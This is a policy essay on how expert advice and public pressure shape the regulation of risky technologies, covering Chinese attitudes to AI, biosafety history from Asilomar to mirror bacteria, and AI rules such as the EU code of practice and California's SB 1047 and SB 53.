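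The fears about AI that do surface in China tend to be about everyday life. In 2023 a businessman in Fuzhou lost 4.3 million yuan to a fraudster who used AI to imitate a friend's face and voice in a video call, and the case was discussed across the country. In July 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that cheap driverless cars were taking their customers, which started a long online argument about jobs. The authorities noticed these concerns, and in December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised a case in which arbitrators had ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man just because AI had taken over his work.

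Doomsday warnings about losing control of AI, by contrast, feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The article suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. This is a journalist's impression, not a poll, but it points to a difficulty for advocates, because people who trust the state to switch off a dangerous machine have little reason to demand new rules about it.

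### Which AI harms could create pressure

Smog was easy to turn into public pressure. People could see it and worried about their children's lungs. They could compare the embassy's readings with the official ones. They could also blame factories and local officials without attacking the party's right to rule.

AI fraud has most of these features. Its victims can go to the police, banks can count the losses, and no official wants to defend the criminals. Harm to children from chatbots is another strong candidate. In 2021 the government limited minors to three hours of online games a week, partly because many parents were worried, and in December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules on AI companions that covered emotional dependence. In both areas a campaigner would be asking the government to do more of what it already does.

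Job losses could produce more anger than either, but the government's response is harder to predict. Dismissed workers share a grievance and often know one another, and censors worry about groups like that. Their demands would also conflict with the official targets for spreading AI through the economy. The government would probably offer compensation and retraining and punish a few companies, while deleting any call for a joint protest.

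Public opinion is unlikely to move Chinese policy on loss of control before an incident. Loss of control has no victims yet, and no public measurement shows that the danger is rising. Citizens have nothing to report to a hotline and regulators have hardly any binding limits to enforce, so the method that worked on factories can't be used here. Nationalists can also easily describe the warning as a foreign attempt to slow China down. Public pressure over fraud or jobs would not automatically produce rules on loss of control either, because a rule that makes companies label fake videos does nothing about a model that escapes its operators.

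A serious accident could change this, but only if people heard about it. In early 2003 officials hid the extent of the SARS epidemic in Beijing until Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists in April. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and began publishing daily figures. An AI accident inside a company or a military laboratory would be easier to hide than a hospital full of patients, and the few engineers who knew about it would take a great personal risk by speaking out.

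## Scientific advice in democracies: biosafety and AI

In a democracy, scientists can publish warnings, testify to legislatures and brief ministers. Being heard is fairly easy compared with China, and turning advice into binding rules is the harder step. Biologists have tried to turn their advice on dangerous research into rules for more than fifty years, so biosafety offers the longest record for judging what experts might achieve with AI.

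### When advice becomes binding

Expert advice takes several forms, and someone other than the expert nearly always has to act before it binds anyone.

| Form of advice | Example | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-imposed limit** | The 1974 pause on some genetic experiments | Nothing in law, only the disapproval of colleagues and employers |
| **Funding condition** | US rules for federally funded laboratories | An agency writes the advice into its grants, which binds only those who take the money |
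| **Statutory advisory board** | Britain's Climate Change Committee | Ministers must consider its advice on carbon budgets and explain any departure from it, but they set the budget |
| **Government scientific office** | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | A president, minister or agency head signs an order |
| **International assessment** | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A government uses the findings in its own laws |
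| **Technical code under a statute** | The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Legislators have already passed the duty, and the code explains how to meet it |

The United States regulates biosafety mainly through conditions on research funding. It has no single biosafety law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes a patchwork of regulations and guidance, some of which covers only federally funded research. Separate regulations apply to anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on a list of especially dangerous ones. Outside that list, a company that pays for its own experiments has much more freedom than a university.

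### From Asilomar to Cambridge city council

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, soon became easy enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

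In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with a scheme that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. This helped the scientists agree within four days, but critics have objected to the omission ever since.

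The advice became binding in June 1976, when the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme and made them a condition of its grants. Until then, experts had decided almost everything, including which risks to consider.

That summer Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately hazardous recombinant-DNA work. Some of its biologists opposed the plan, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, sided with them. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such work for three months, and later extended the pause. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, who questioned scientists from both sides for months. The board concluded that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made these conditions a city ordinance, which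 applied to companies as well as universities.

Congress considered more than a dozen bills to do the same nationally, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed. From 1978, British health and safety regulations required anyone planning such experiments to notify the authorities, regardless of who funded the work.

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the 1974 pause. The experiments they later resumed caused no epidemic, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Most biologists concluded that they had overestimated the danger, although no one can tell from the absence of an accident how much the early precautions helped.

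The pause also had advantages that AI lacks. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and nobody had a product to sell. Far more people signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training, but no leading developer announced one.

### Influenza and the limits of expert review

The next dispute concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve. By 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. By then the US government had an advisory board for such problems, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board recommended that journals publish the results without the details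 needed to repeat them.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in their research, which ended up lasting about a year. A World Health Organization meeting, with many flu specialists present, favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper but only 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full. One dissenting board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce a vote for publication.

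The board's advice had no legal force, and no one asked for it until the NIH had paid for the experiments and the viruses existed. The government responded in 2012 with a policy requiring agencies to review certain studies of listed pathogens for possible misuse.

Laboratory accidents prompted the White House to intervene in gain-of-function research. In the summer of 2014, American officials disclosed that government scientists had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and that others had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That July, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens, and a rival group defended the research. In October, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

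The pause lasted until December 2017. During it, the advisory board spent about a year and a half on the question and recommended extra review for the small share of studies that might create a pandemic pathogen. The health department then set up a committee to do these reviews, but the committee depended on the NIH to send it projects and reviewed only a handful in its first several years. Either very little research was dangerous enough to need the extra review, or the NIH, which wanted to fund the work, was reading the criteria narrowly.

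So elected leaders imposed the pause, and experts largely wrote its replacement. Experts also did much of the work on the 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which would have combined the separate review systems into one but never took effect.

### COVID-19 and the politicians

Scientists still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Many think the virus spread to people from animals, while others suspect it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where an American organisation had used NIH money to support research on bat coronaviruses. The dispute turned gain-of-function research from a specialist question into a partisan one. Many Republicans came to believe that the scientists who had supervised the research were responsible for a cover-up.

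The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. A government can reasonably restrict such research whether or not it caused the COVID-19 pandemic, so Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* is too quick to criticize the order as an attempt to act on a theory without evidence. But the order's timing and wording leave little doubt that the dispute over COVID-19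 gave the subject its political force.

The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the policy took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July. It differs from the older rules in both what it forbids and what it reviews.

Federal agencies may no longer fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a project might produce such an outcome, the researcher and a university committee must assess it, and a new national review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy covers biological agents generally, whereas earlier rules relied partly on lists of agents.

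The policy also requires researchers to certify whether their work falls into these categories, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A violation can cost an institution its current grants and up to five years of future life-science funding. Agencies must treat compliance as "material" to payment, a legal term that makes it easier to sue a university for fraud if it certifies falsely. These penalties are much stronger than any that followed from Asilomar, but they still depend on federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute.

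Some supporters of tighter control dislike the result. Lipsitch, who had argued for limits in 2014, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. He has some reason to worry, because the policy prohibits the seven kinds of work outright, yet includes a footnote instruction to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, without explaining how much benefit would be enough.

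Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and these were to stay suspended until agencies had new guidance and review procedures. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, warned that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, though its strategy chief also told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

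The NIH notified grantees of the policy on 28 July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The next day Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH's infectious-disease institute during the pandemic, appeared before a Senate committee. *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* (Zdan, 2026) shows that the hearing put the same research back in the news. Politicians had taken over the decision about which risks were acceptable, leaving experts to apply the politicians' categories.

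### Mirror bacteria: a warning before any accident

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" molecules and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the RAND think tank, estimates that it could become possible in perhaps 10 to 30 years. Mirror life is therefore an unusually clean test of whether experts can persuade governments before anything has gone wrong.

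Scientists first saw mirror life as an opportunity. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a magazine article by Stephen Ornes, describes a four-day workshop in February 2019 where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and picked mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. Ornes reports that in the same year the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity problems that included mirror life. Someone on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team had suggested looking into the danger.

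Thirty-eight scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published their warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), in *Science* in December 2024, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria.

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that help trigger an immune response.
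2. Bacteria regularly leak through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply instead.
3. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them.
4. Some bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror versions could probably find food outdoors.
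5. Scientists could build in safeguards, but evolution or human error might defeat them, and someone else could remove them on purpose.

The group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they were safe. It asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating them, and funders not to support it. It also wanted to stop anyone from making certain precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, but not to restrict research on mirror-image drugs. Those drugs are the field's main expected benefit, and chemists can already make them without a living cell.

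The fourth step may be the weakest. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. Adamala and colleagues accept that it would struggle to use many natural nutrients, but think that freedom from predators might make up for this. No one can settle the disagreement by experiment without coming close to building a mirror bacterium. Because the expected benefits are small, the case for not building one holds even if the danger is quite uncertain.

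Unlike most people who issue warnings, the organisers kept working on the problem afterwards. A new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, paid for meetings and briefings. It asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to hold a workshop, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) acknowledges the fund's financial support. Hundreds of scientists and policy specialists at meetings in Asilomar and Paris agreed that safeguards were needed, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). More usefully, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the technical analysis and supported its main findings.

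Funders have acted less formally. China's main science foundation and the European Commission both supported work on mirror-image biology, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that those projects have since shrunk or ended. But in October 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues were still asking public and private funders to promise not to pay for mirror bacteria. They warned that a determined programme costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the time needed to create them, and that if only a few funders refused, researchers would go to others.

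#### What governments did

The United States has gone furthest. Its July 2026 policy, issued nineteen months after the *Science* article, includes the creation of mirror organisms among the work that federal agencies may not fund. The article plausibly led to this provision, because policy had hardly mentioned the subject before, but nobody has published an account of who added it. The COVID-19 dispute would have led politicians to produce a policy of this kind anyway, and the experts probably contributed one item to it.

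That item is a footnote that mentions neither the precursors Adamala and colleagues wanted to control nor the supplier monitoring they suggested. The policy also bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gives China and Iran as examples. The scientists had asked for any work on countermeasures to be open and international, which is now harder for Americans to arrange with Chinese colleagues.

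Britain has promised less. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report, commits ministers to work with experts to understand mirror biology and identify its risks, and lists it among medium- and longer-term concepts. In GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund describes this as a commitment to work towards mitigating the risks. The wording is broad enough to make that a fair reading, but no British rule has changed. The Fund also cites explainers from the World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, which spread knowledge but are not binding.

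China's response has come mainly from scientists and from bodies outside the government. Three of the warning's authors work mainly at Chinese institutions. One of them is Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, whose biosafety centre led the drafting of an international code of conduct that the *Science* article cites as a model. In November 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association hosted a meeting of American and Chinese experts in Beijing, and later issued a joint statement that mirror life "should never be created". As NTI explains, the dialogue was unofficial. China's biosecurity law gives the government broad powers over dangerous research, but it has not announced a specific ban on mirror organisms.

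The most prominent sceptic, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, is also Chinese. Zhu builds mirror-image molecules, and in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) he asks how close scientists are to making a mirror organism. According to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, he wants policymakers to distinguish useful molecules from hypothetical organisms that are still a distant prospect. That distinction is hard to draw for a mirror ribosome, which would let a laboratory make mirror proteins in quantity. Zhu values it as a research tool, but anyone building a mirror cell would need one too. He has a professional stake in the answer, but he also knows the chemistry better than most of the people who might regulate it.

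So far, scientists have given up very little under the agreement. Ireland (2026) observes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though almost everyone opposes it. The agreement will be tested when a regulator has to stop a useful experiment because of what it might lead to.

### AI: more knowledge than rules

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a Bletchley Park summit called by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The declaration imposed no duties, but the summit led to two lasting sources of expert knowledge: government testing institutes and an international scientific report.

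Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak had set up earlier that year. It hired researchers from leading laboratories and tested models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier Trends Report*, on how fast those abilities were growing. Companies gave it access voluntarily, and it had no power to demand a model or delay a launch. In July 2026, after the institute had spent more than two years studying biological risks from AI, the UK Government was still only planning to "scope options to legislate" on them, among other subjects.

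In February 2025 British ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. In June the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models, with more emphasis on foreign ones and on security flaws. That September OpenAI reported that the centre's testers had found vulnerabilities in one of OpenAI's agents. The company fixed them, so expert testing changed a product without any change in the rules.

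The Bletchley summit led directly to the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led about a hundred experts, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. They published an interim version in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The report summarises evidence and disagreements and, by design, recommends no policies.

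Governments approve the summary of each climate panel report line by line. That slows the work and softens some wording, but it makes it awkward for governments to deny later what they approved. Bengio's writers, by contrast, had the final say over their text, so they could write more frankly and quickly, but governments could also ignore them more easily. At the Paris summit in February 2025, weeks after the full report appeared, the American vice president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

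The European Union is the clearest case of experts writing something close to law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent academics and other specialists, including Bengio, to chair the drafting. They produced three drafts, took comments from roughly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups, and published the final code in July 2025.

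Its safety chapter names loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, alongside cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way, so a company that refuses has to show some other way of meeting them.

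The drafters had influence because legislators had already created a legal duty and left part of it for experts to define. Bengio chaired both the international report and part of this code. The two drew on much the same evidence, but only the code affects what a company must do. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026. A scientific panel can formally alert it to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to act.

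### How expert advice fails in democracies

When experts disagree in public, politicians can choose the ones they like. In 2014 a minister could have found eminent virologists for and against gain-of-function research, and a minister today could find eminent experts on either side of whether AI threatens human extinction. Opposing open letters with equally famous signatories are a warning sign. A joint assessment helps if it identifies the exact point in dispute, such as how mirror bacteria would feed, but one that hides the disagreement will be discredited at the first hearing.

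Conflicts of interest do more lasting damage, because the people who understand a danger often depend on the work that creates it. The NIH both funded flu research and decided which projects needed outside review. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may defend research that leads towards mirror bacteria because it is their own. In AI, government testers need the goodwill of the companies whose models they examine. Funding can also come from people worried about the risk. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund helped pay for the National Academies workshop and for another that Gillum and Daemmrich describe in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. Paying for a meeting doesn't determine its conclusions, but it makes the German committee's separate examination more valuable as evidence.

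Much good advice never acquires legal force. This is easy to miss when an institution is busy holding conferences, publishing reports and hiring staff. An advocate can ask which official has to respond to a finding, by what date, and what happens to a developer that ignores it. Most of the work that followed the Bletchley summit did not require anyone to respond.

A new governing party can also discard experts along with the policies they wrote. The 2024 biosafety rules took years of consultation and were dropped the day before they were due to start. Policies that rest on an executive order or an agency's guidance are the easiest to reverse. The danger grows when opponents come to associate a field with one party, as happened to American virology after 2020. The two AI institutes survived by changing their names and dropping some of their subjects. For anyone mainly worried about catastrophic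 risks, that was probably an acceptable trade-off, since the institutes kept testing for cyber and biological dangers.

### Should experts make these decisions?

The case for letting scientists regulate their own research rests on competence and speed. Biologists spotted the hazards of recombinant DNA before any legislator had heard of it, and they stopped work within months. They could also relax the rules when the danger proved smaller than they had feared, which legislators find hard to do. When politicians define a danger broadly and leave scientists to guess what they meant, research can stop, as the tuberculosis suspensions show.

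However, knowing how likely an accident is isn't enough to decide how much risk the neighbours should bear. The flu researchers of 2011 would have gained publications and grants from their work, while people who had never heard of them would have shared the harm if the virus had escaped. Experts also tend to choose questions they can answer, as the Asilomar organisers did when they left out weapons and ethics. And a scientific body that governs its own members can look self-serving even when it is right, which makes it easy for an angry politician to dismiss.

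Cambridge divided responsibility better than either side usually proposes. Experts explained the risks and had to answer hostile questions, residents decided what they would accept, and the elected council made that decision law. The residents did not panic, and they let the research continue. Cambridge is only one city, with an unusually educated population and months to deliberate, and a national government facing a fast-moving technology may have neither. But the city's 1977 ordinance bound private laboratories, which the federal policy of 2026 still does not do.

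## Persuading ministers, legislators and regulators in democracies

The Cambridge residents' verdict became binding only when the city council voted for it. Someone in public office always has to take that step. On the elite route, much of the work comes after that person agrees, because opponents can still weaken a bill, get it vetoed or leave it unfunded.

### From a first meeting to an enforced rule

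1. Find out who can take the decision. In Britain it is usually a minister with a few advisers. In France, EU law already settles most rules on AI and the rest depends largely on the staff of the president and a few ministers, so two or three well-briefed advisers can matter more than dozens of deputies. An American state bill needs committee chairs, both houses and the governor.
2. Offer a text that the official can use, such as a draft clause, an amendment or a question to put to a minister. Officials are short of time, and they are more likely to call back someone who has helped with whatever they are working on that month.
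3. Gain a sponsor who will spend time and reputation on the measure.
4. Get the text through amendment. It helps to decide beforehand which clauses can go and which one the bill exists for.
5. Secure the signature. A governor or president can undo two years of work in an afternoon.
6. Make sure that an agency has the money, staff and legal power to apply the rule.

An adviser who wants to stay welcome may keep putting off the subject of catastrophe. Private advice also gets little correction. Critics point out bad arguments in a public campaign, but an official who reads one in a private memo may stop replying, and other groups then lose access to that official without learning why.

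### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) why organised business so often gets its way. He compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, a subject that matters a great deal to company managers but very little to voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because they knew the subject better than politicians did, legislators and journalists deferred to them, and no politician could win many votes by opposing them. When the public pays attention to an issue, as it does to executive pay, politicians can gain by taking on business, and their opponents' expertise counts for less.

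Culpepper's argument suggests that an AI bill is most vulnerable to business lobbying after public attention has moved on, during late amendments, the writing of technical standards and the budget. Companies still pay people to attend meetings at those stages. But quiet politics favours business only where business opposes the policy. For example, the American ban on funding mirror organisms was made in a footnote with little public attention, and no industry was making money from the organisms.

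Money is a weaker advantage in lobbying than many people assume. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington and found that the richer side was only slightly more likely to win. On about six in ten issues, policy had not changed after four years. The researchers suspect that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by the wealthy. Anyone who wants a new duty on AI developers has to overcome that inertia, which favors developers who oppose it.

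### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to make AI developers guard against catastrophe. The version the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer could not release such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

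Many in Silicon Valley opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Several Californian members of Congress also objected. In August, after talks with industry, legislators replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped a planned regulatory agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of the amendments came from the developer Anthropic, according to the title of Crouse (2024), *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*).

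Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a threshold based on model size would give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model.

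The first objection has some force, because computing power is a rough guide to danger and better training methods let developers get the same abilities with less computing power. But it supports covering more models, which the bill's opponents did not want, and a year later Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold. The second objection is weak for catastrophic risks, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even when other people use it for harmless tasks like homework.

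Opponents had better arguments than the ones Newsom stressed. There was no agreed way to measure whether a risk was "unreasonable", so developers could not be sure they were complying. The bill also covered modified copies of a model, and a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't control what other people do with them.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later co-wrote one of the warnings about mirror bacteria. Their June 2025 report recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)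 cites the experts in its opening findings, so the link between their advice and the law is unusually easy to document.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same number of operations, with the main duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million |
| **Harm to prevent** | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
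| **Before training** | A safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | No equivalent duty |
| **Release** | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| **Outside checks** | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| **Oversight** | Attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general and the state's emergency services office |

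The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* fairly calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 makes developers publish a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. These lighter duties probably explain the governor's signature better than any change in the threshold does, since a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the developers who cross it only have to write reports.

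SB 53 still has some provisions that are rare elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. China's 2023 rules exempt such models.

Amendments between July and September weakened the bill further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final act has none. The July text also required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The final act requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a foreign spy agency without having to report it under this law. Few voters could have noticed such small changes of wording, and Culpepper would expect business to do well in these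 conditions, though the public documents do not show who asked for the changes.

Vote counts can also mislead, because a bill may change between votes. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for senators, records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 in May, before the Assembly added the duties on frontier developers. The Assembly passed the fuller version by 45 to 7 in September.

The same analysis reprints the objections of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which called the risk of a model escaping control too abstract to regulate without clear technical criteria. This objection is partly right, because the act gives precise figures for deaths and dollars but no test for loss of control. The group's warning about burdens on start-ups is much less convincing, given the act's $500 million revenue threshold. The group also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing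 costs that does not appear in the final text.

California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing the law would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost, but the bill provided no money. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford, so the law depends heavily on whistleblowers and on companies' fear of embarrassment.

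### New York and the 99–1 vote

Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Like SB 1047, the bill would have forbidden releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers.

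In both California and New York, the legislature passed a bill that could block a release, but the governor would accept only a duty to disclose. These are only two cases, and Hochul could copy California's compromise. Still, an advocate drafting a third bill should probably find out what the governor will sign before lobbying the legislature for a year.

Developers who dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of President Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican governors, state attorneys general of both parties and child-safety groups had campaigned against it. A late compromise between Ted Cruz, its main backer, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had also collapsed.

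The margin overstates senators' opposition to the ban. Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The vote was also not a judgement on catastrophic risk, since many opponents cared about children, musicians' voices or states' rights. But it shows how veto points can protect an existing safety law, because the ban's supporters now had to build the coalition.

Efforts to block state AI laws continued in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the threat depended on judges and on withholding federal grants. Blocking state rules was still a main aim of the industry's election spending the following summer (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

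### Washington in 2026: permission without a statute

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its central part, as Reddy describes it in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, directed national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify, and give the government access to it up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require licences.

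Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which had been publicly available for only three days. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Anthropic restored its two models on 1 July.

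Export controls are an awkward fit for chatbots. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but a chatbot's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release. The department could have classified the models as controlled items, but the category for that was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

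Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result is licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same view by late June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress, which is on the political left, later agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The argument is persuasive about what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, because a company that has seen a rival's product disappear will not treat a request as optional.

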